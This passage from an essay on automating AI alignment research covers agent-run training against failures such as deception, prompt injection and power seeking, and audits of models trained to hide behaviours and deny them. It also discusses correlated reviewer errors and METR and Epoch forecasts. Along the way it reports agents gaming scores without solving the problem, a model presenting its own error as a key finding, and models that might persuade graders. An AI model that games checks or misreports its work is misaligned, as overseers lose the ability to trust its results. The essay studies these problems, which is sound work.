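| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States what it believes is false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
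| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information improperly | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Adds claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
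| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The results behind the low figure for sycophancy vary widely. The best method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. They then applied a leading method for each failure to a larger model, and the gains held. The largest of these models had about 14 billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards.

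The most independent check was a behavioural audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model being tested. A judge model then scores the worst thing the tested model did from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

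But the size of the improvement varied widely. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have done little to improve audit results.

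The methods also made the model worse at following exact instructions. Its scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged this ability, general knowledge or arithmetic, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 points. The original abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues changed this to "largely preserving" in a later version, retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

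In both of Anthropic's experiments, agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

### From small models to a commercial one

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. This time the agent could only create training data, not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

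The August result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but it tests something different. In April, people took a method found on small models and tried it on a commercial one. In August, the agent searched on the commercial model directly, so it could discard whatever didn't work there. It was also scored on the same kind of audit it had been trying to do well on, while Anthropic's normal training has to serve many other purposes. The comparison shows that an agent can find useful training data for a large model when it gets feedback from that model, but not that the agent's version would be as safe as the released one in ordinary use.

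### Did the researchers have a fair chance?

Wen and colleagues don't report how many hours their two researchers worked in April. If both worked eight hours a day for seven days, they worked 112 hours in total, and the agents had about seven times as long. The costs were closer. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour in August, and at that rate 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing, compared with $18,000 for the agents including computing.

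A bigger problem is that the researchers tuned methods that others had published, while the agents could invent their own. The 0.23 is therefore a fair measure of what existing methods could do after a week of tuning, but not of what two people could have invented in that week. Still, a score this low is plausible. EleutherAI, an open research group, had earlier trained a larger student with the same kind of 0.5-billion-parameter teacher on 21 datasets. Most of its attempts to improve the training also failed, and only one change showed signs of helping consistently.

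For the August study, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Five agents worked at about $4 an hour each, so a search of that length cost roughly $130 in model use, not counting the graphics processors or the literature survey.

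But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts per failure, so their best score also benefits from luck. An agent whose method damaged the model's other abilities could try again, whereas a researcher whose idea did so got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

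The averages for deception exaggerate the difference further, because the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages every idea. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these averages as 85% for the agents and 20% for six researchers. In the same summary, the agents' best method is only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were also similar. Both trained the model to answer a question under pressure the way it answers it without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The researcher had included a similar safeguard but couldn't test and adjust it.

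In a better-controlled comparison from the same study, which gets less attention, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups had the same feedback and the same amount of computing per attempt, and they did about equally well. This is good evidence that a single idea from an experienced person adds little when agents have a clear score and a survey of the literature. The comparison didn't test how well the researchers would have done with 150 attempts of their own, and researchers at leading laboratories might have offered stronger ideas.

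### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

Finding an unknown failure is harder to score than training away a known one, but researchers can score it by planting the failure themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

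With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A version in which the agent wrote the openings itself gave no improvement. The gains also depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour was trained in. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. Most of the benefit disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations and then had the stricter training against confessing.

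Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times it couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or it had the evidence but didn't work out what behaviour would explain it. These are failures to interpret results, even though the final answer is easy to mark.

Interpretability agents have similar trouble. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and asked them to find the feature inside a model that best represents each one. A sparse autoencoder had already split the model's activity into 131,072 candidate features. The agents wrote test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature for each concept. The scores below are out of 100, but a feature's prominence score can exceed 100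 if it beats the experts' choice.

| Measure | Best agent | Features chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence: how strongly the feature responds compared with all the others | 75.35 | 100 |
| Selectivity: whether it responds to the concept and not to similar text | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering: whether strengthening it brings the concept into the model's writing | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Average of all three | 65.82 | 85.56 |

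A different agent led on each of the three measures. The low steering score probably makes the agents look worse than they are, because the tool they used showed how features responded to text but not what happened when someone strengthened them. Some of the experts' features, by contrast, came from a public list that people already used for steering. But Tan and colleagues read the agents' work and found that the agents frequently misinterpreted their measurements, which the missing steering data doesn't explain.

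A good score can mislead in this field too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs its own experiments to explain how parts of a model carry out a computation. The agent looked competitive when the researchers compared its explanations with published ones, but they then found several flaws in scoring agents this way. Agreement with a published explanation is weak evidence if that explanation is incomplete or wrong.

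### What this means for the predicted order

The five-feature rule ranked experiment code first, with literature search and the search for a better method tied for second. Agents have now written experiment code and searched for better methods without a person doing any of the work, and their results were at least as good as those of the people they were compared with. By the standard used here, those two stages are automated when the models are small and the score is fixed.

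The evidence on literature search is thinner. When Chen and colleagues cut the agents off from the internet, the agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with a literature survey prepared in advance and 20.7% without one. But each condition was run only once, and a useful survey can still miss important papers. Debugging is also hard to judge. The agents ran and repaired their own training jobs, but these took 30 minutes in August and less than two hours in April. A silent error is much harder to find and fix in a run lasting weeks on thousands of chips, so neither experiment can confirm that debugging belongs in the middle of the ranking.

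Success at raising a given score fits all three ranking rules, so it doesn't help choose between them. Better evidence for the five-feature rule comes from writing test cases, which only that rule placed early. Petri's AI auditor invents its own situations, and the best *AuditBench* tool worked because of its AI-written openings. This support is partial, because people still wrote Petri's instructions and scoring guides. Agents also have trouble interpreting evidence. This fits the five-feature rule, which placed reading ambiguous results late, and counts against the popular Moravec ranking, which placed that stage early.

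The experiments support a rough division between early and late stages. They don't establish the exact order within the early group, because the agents did all of those tasks in the same runs. Researchers also chose the problems partly because agents were well suited to them. Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score.

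### Why designing evaluations becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They mean finding data, models and measures on which agents can keep improving without merely fitting the test. If an agent can try 150 methods in two days, a shortage of methods no longer slows the work. Progress then depends on whether the highest-scoring method is also the one that best fixes the problem.

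Chen and colleagues show how much this depends on the choice of benchmarks. They gave a team of agents a single prompt injection benchmark to improve, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Of three related benchmarks, the method did well on one, closed only 2.0% of the gap on another, and made the model worse on the last (−11.9%). When they repeated the test with jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

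Extra checks can also change which method ranks first. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check got 21.6, so without the check on refusals the agents would have appeared to make more than twice as much progress.

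People did most of this design work. Before admitting a benchmark to the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand. They checked that the labels were right, that the questions provoked the behaviour, and that the benchmark wasn't too similar to the others. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of people and agents creating benchmarks together, also found that people still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas.

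Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually ease this bottleneck. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AI systems to judge work that has no exact score, such as a research plan. The method would have to carry over reliably to new tasks and larger models, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents haven't found one that does yet. Agents also need a benchmark to work against, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. They add that other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt far slower than the 30-minute runs in their study.

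## Checking the ranking: alignment work that people must judge

AI agents can improve scores on metrics that people choose, so the slow part of alignment research is increasingly the work that has no metric, such as deciding what to measure or whether a system is safe to deploy. Forecasts about this work often merge the question of when AI will be able to do it to a professional standard with the question of when people will be able to tell that a given piece of it is good enough to rely on.

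### Ability and trust can arrive years apart

For a sorting program, the two dates are nearly the same, because anyone can run the tests as soon as AI has written the code. In science, they have sometimes been decades apart. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. He was right about that, though wrong about the mechanism, but most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor.

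Researchers can also trust an idea too early. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a supposed medium that carried light. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it on little evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

A rough calculation shows how long it can take to establish trust even if the AI system never makes a mistake. Suppose a laboratory wants to be 95% confident that a system gets fewer than 1% of its judgements badly wrong. It checks n judgements picked at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more, it needs

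0.99^n < 0.05

which means checking 299 judgements. If a program can check one a second, that takes five minutes. If an expert needs three weeks for each, it takes one expert 17 years, or ten experts about 90 weeks. By then developers would have replaced the system several times, and a good record for the old version is only partial evidence about the new one. The calculation also assumes that the experts are always right, which is doubtful for the hardest judgements.

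AI could therefore automate a task well before anyone could confirm that it had.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts the work by how well people can evaluate it. The easiest work to evaluate improves a measurable score. For example, anyone can see that a training method has recovered more of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a strong student, even without understanding why it works.

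Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate. If researchers report that a kind of training makes a model deceptive, no single number can show whether they are right, but others can repeat the experiment, vary it and test the claim's predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of judging such work in fields like biology and physics. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. He compares it to philosophy and futurism, where people's record is worse.

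Carlsmith's strategy of automating experimental work first follows from this order, because the extra labour could then go into studying evaluation. Agents could test, for instance, whether watching two AI systems debate helps a judge spot a bad argument, or whether a model trained to be honest about easy questions stays honest about hard ones. Researchers can score these experiments by choosing questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. If a method works on those questions, they would have some reason to trust it on conceptual research, where nobody knows the answers. Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could build a minimal automated researcher without major conceptual advances that they couldn't test.

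The strongest reply in the discussion of the essay was that experimental work already depends on conceptual judgement about what is being measured. The reader who made it had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, and found estimates of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. One group had probably measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assumed that this was the same as reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so to find the mistake someone has to ask whether the researchers measured what they thought they had.

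Alignment research has the same problem. Chen and colleagues' agents found a method that did well on one prompt injection benchmark and badly on another. More runs could not have shown which benchmark better represents the attacks that matter.

Carlsmith answered that he defines conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. Likewise, once someone suggests that the two laboratories measured different things, an experiment can probably settle whether they did. Carlsmith also expected commercial pressure to make AI good at this kind of thinking, since all of science needs it.

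That is a good answer for ideas already proposed, but it doesn't deal with omissions. The same reader pointed out that people can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing something important, but not a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that developers face this problem wherever they want good suggestions from AI, including in research to make AI more capable.

A team looking for a faster training method can benefit from one good idea even if the AI missed three better ones, but a team assessing whether a model is safe needs to know that nobody has missed a serious danger. Laboratories could therefore reasonably start relying on AI to find problems some time before they rely on it to report that there are none.

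Another reader suspected that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

### Errors that reviewers share

A laboratory might try to compensate for weak judgement by having several reviewers check each result. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If they all miss the same flaws, the probability is 20%, so the other two reviewers add nothing. Each reviewer's miss rate is the same in both cases.

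Errors can also overlap partly. Suppose that none of the reviewers can see 10% of flaws, and that each misses one in nine of the others. Each still misses 20% overall, but the chance that all three miss a flaw is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

or about 10%, more than twelve times the figure for independent errors. Adding a hundred more reviewers of the same kind would not bring it below 10%.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases too, which partly explains why whole scientific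 fields have sometimes been wrong. But Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's, and harder to spot.

One reason they give is that training rewards work that looks right to reviewers. In an invented example, a batch of research has 100 flaws, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. Further training then teaches the agents to avoid exactly the flaws that reviewers caught. The next batch has 26 flaws, eight obvious and 18 subtle, and reviewers working at the same rates catch nine and miss 17. The number of flaws found has fallen by 88%, but the number missed has fallen by only 35%. The work has improved, but anyone who judges quality by how many flaws reviewers find will greatly overestimate the improvement. If the agents also produce ten times as much work, reviewers will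 miss 170 flaws, up from 26 in the first batch.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming\_test.py", and the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the name. A human reviewer might not think to check the file name. Later, agents might present arguments that people can't follow at all.

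Laboratories can measure some of this overlap by planting flaws in finished research. If three reviewers each miss 100 of 500 planted flaws, all three will miss about four of the same flaws if their errors are independent, and 100 if their errors are identical. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Any such test covers only the kinds of flaw that people, or their AI tools, can think of.

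Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people judge badly, and find unsolved problems in both. Developers could train an agent on a related task that is easier to judge and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the new ones won't either. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. Some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and no existing method is good at combining uncertain conclusions that depend on one another.

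### What Epoch AI found when it graded real work

Epoch AI has tested how well AI now does work that people must judge. It gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported an average score of 65% for the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They warned that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task if a person had handed it in.

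The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. A program can easily count the missing answers, but recognising that the experimenter caused them requires knowing what the experiment was supposed to measure.

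A second round in November covered six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to differences in this kind of work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings.

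Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a practical example of the shared-error problem. If a laboratory used a model to review the model's own research, the reviewer would have the same weaknesses as the author.

If the tasks and marking stayed much the same, the best average rose by 17 points in about three weeks, which is fast for work that depends on judgement. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gain may again have come from the easier requirements. On the other hand, removing tasks as AI masters them keeps Epoch's average low. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it.

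### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert two hours, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

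To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes a kind of average, the geometric mean, of the successful times. It then runs an agent on the tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If the horizon is eight hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

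The curve doesn't show how much an agent's success varies among tasks of similar length. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

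Most importantly for alignment research, the tasks used to measure the horizon have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. They are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

### METR's report of November 2026

Early in 2026, METR (2026) described its original trend as time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually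 matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

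Doublings also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested tasks that are hard to score, and found that models were improving on those too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". The article also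 reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design could clear the bar without being useful, or the second statement covers mostly older models.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) also used a set of conceptual arguments in its September review of Opus 5.5. A test like this can show that a model is worse than people, but if the answer key consists of people's ratings, the test can't easily show that a model has become better than those raters.

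METR's reviews of single models show a similar contrast. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some hard software tasks that no public model it had tested could do. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR (2026) still thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain.

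### Does checkability predict ability or trust?

The five-feature rule gives points for checkability on the assumption that AI masters easily checked tasks early. If AI is improving nearly as fast at judgement, checkability will predict the order in which people can trust AI with tasks better than the order in which AI becomes able to do them.

There is good reason to think that how easily a task can be checked still predicts how well AI models do it. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that tasks without automatic checks may not have sped up as much. In both Epoch's graded work and METR's tests, the same models did better on defined tasks than on open-ended ones, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

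Data from the laboratories support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At that ratio, a benchmark horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work at OpenAI. Checkability is probably only part of the reason, because real work also depends on background knowledge that a self-contained test leaves out.

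The counterargument is that the gap might close quickly. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on internal work would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so 18 months is probably too short. Even a lag of a few years would be small compared with the errors in the old rankings, which put publishable mathematics 33 years too late.

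AI also mastered some hard-to-check work early, such as school essays. Bowkis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing work that is hard to specify from work that people judge badly. A good essay is hard to specify, but people recognise one well enough to train a model. This suggests revising the rule so that ability depends mainly on whether people's judgements are accurate enough to learn from, even if they are slow to put into words, and trust depends mainly on whether people can detect the mistakes that remain after training.

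The four stages that the rule placed last differ on these points. The checking times below are rough estimates.

| Stage | Evidence on ability by November 2026 | How people could confirm good work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ambiguous results | GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a finding | Remove the suspected fault and rerun the experiment, in days or weeks |
| Designing the measure | METR rated newer models' evaluations as borderline | Try the measure on models with known faults, in weeks; unknown faults have no such test |
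| Choosing the question | Models suggested good directions but weak experiments | Wait a year or more, and still not know what the rejected questions would have produced |
| Judging whether a system is safe enough | Only indirect: models rated philosophical arguments worse than people did | No safe direct test for a system far more capable than people |

The evidence so far supports using checkability for both orders, but with more confidence for trust. AI is still worse at judgement than at tasks with a score, as the rule predicted. It is much less certain how fast AI is catching up, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because people can measure a model's judgement only as far as they can judge its answers. Past that point, a model's scores might stop rising even as its work kept improving, or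 they might keep rising because the model was getting better at persuading the graders.

Designing measures is the stage of research where AI seems most likely to become capable before people can trust its work. METR's researchers can judge an AI-designed test of programming skill partly by running it and seeing whether stronger models do better, but they have no equivalent way to check a test for hidden aims in a model that can tell when people are testing it. Errors at this stage also spread further than most. If an agent designs a flawed measure of honesty and hundreds of other agents then search for training methods that raise scores on it, the scores can go up while all their results inherit the flaw.

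## Turning the ranking into a dated forecast

The nine-stage ranking gives an order that fits almost any set of dates. AI might automate the stages over ten years, with a long wait before the last ones, or automate all nine within a few months. A forecaster has to estimate how far apart the stages will be before dating any one of them, because the dates of the late stages depend heavily on that spacing.

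### One after another, or nearly together

A commenter on *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* argued that the fields would all be automated at nearly the same time, because all research uses the same core skills, with specialised knowledge of each field on top. In the commenter's view, models already have the knowledge but lack the general ability to explore an open question. A system with that ability should be able to automate every field. Agents may produce incremental papers before then, but a field stagnates unless somebody develops concepts that go beyond its current agenda.

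Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* makes the best case for a sequence, by distinguishing between automating procedures that people have designed and automating research itself, including the ideas. For evaluations, Hobbhahn expects AI to start by building more complex test environments, then to learn from experts' earlier evaluations, then to improve environments continuously to a person's specification, and only in the last step to decide which dangers to test for. Some safety work would hardly speed up at all, because improving the physical security of hardware and changing how an organisation behaves can both take years.

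These views conflict less than they seem to, because the commenter was comparing fields, while the ranking compares stages. If every field needs the same kind of judgement to finish a project, they will all reach full automation together, even if agents took over the coding years earlier. Hobbhahn also expects the automation of research itself to look much the same across fields.

People still disagree about how long the wait is between the early stages and the late ones. So far there has clearly been a wait. Agents now write experiment code without help, but as recently as June METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

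Faster progress would shorten the time between automating early and late stages of research, even if no general ability suddenly appeared. If a late stage involves tasks eight times as long as an early one, METR's time horizon has to double three times between them. That would take 21 months at seven months per doubling, but only about 11 at the recent rate of 3.6 months. The calculation probably underestimates the delay, because late-stage tasks are harder to check as well as longer, but it shows how stages automated strictly in order could seem almost simultaneous to anyone planning a career or a research budget.

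### Why the last stages decide the pace

Amdahl's law also covers work that gets faster without becoming instant. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 60% of the work runs 20 times faster, the whole runs 1 / (0.4 + 0.03), or about 2.3, times faster. If 90% does, the whole runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 6.9, times faster. Speeding up the already automated tasks further adds little. In the 60% case, making them 200 times faster instead of 20 raises the overall speed-up only from 2.3 to 2.5. In the 90% case, helping people do the remaining tenth twice as fast raises it from 6.9 to 10.5, while making the automated tasks instantaneous would raise it only to 10.

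The formula assumes that p is a share of working time before automation, that the stages follow one another without overlap, and that each project needs the same amount of work as before. It also assumes that nobody has to check what the machines produce. If checking takes time equal to 5% of the old total, the 6.9 falls to 5.1. The formula can also underestimate the speedup, since a team whose experiments take little effort can try twenty questions instead of one and make up for choosing them less well.

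### What the current measurements cover

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude itself rated the work on Epoch AI's scale. AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, so the work doesn't count as automated by the definition used here. The 26% also covers model development in general, so a forecaster can't derive a figure for alignment work from it.

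If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the company's research would run only 1.35 times as fast. METR's evidence points to a larger speedup, probably because AI is also speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Their estimate from the benchmark index behind this conclusion was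 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The same calculation gives 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't investigate much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

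METR measured how fast models become more capable, which helps a forecaster estimate how quickly the alignment problem is arriving. The measurement also provides some evidence about the coding and training work that capabilities and alignment research share. Its main gap for alignment is that it provides almost no evidence on whether anyone is getting faster at designing measures or judging safety.

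Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on better algorithms as well as on computing power for training. If faster growth in computing isn't the cause, progress in algorithms must be two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as fast.
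3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This provides only limited confirmation, because METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Under Cotra's second assumption, an alignment team with ten times the labour but no extra computing power would progress only about 3.2 times as fast. How a laboratory divides its computing power could therefore matter as much to alignment as how good its agents are.

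Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 1 plus 80% of METR's extra 0.9. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

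Several methods gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much speed-up each benchmark point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

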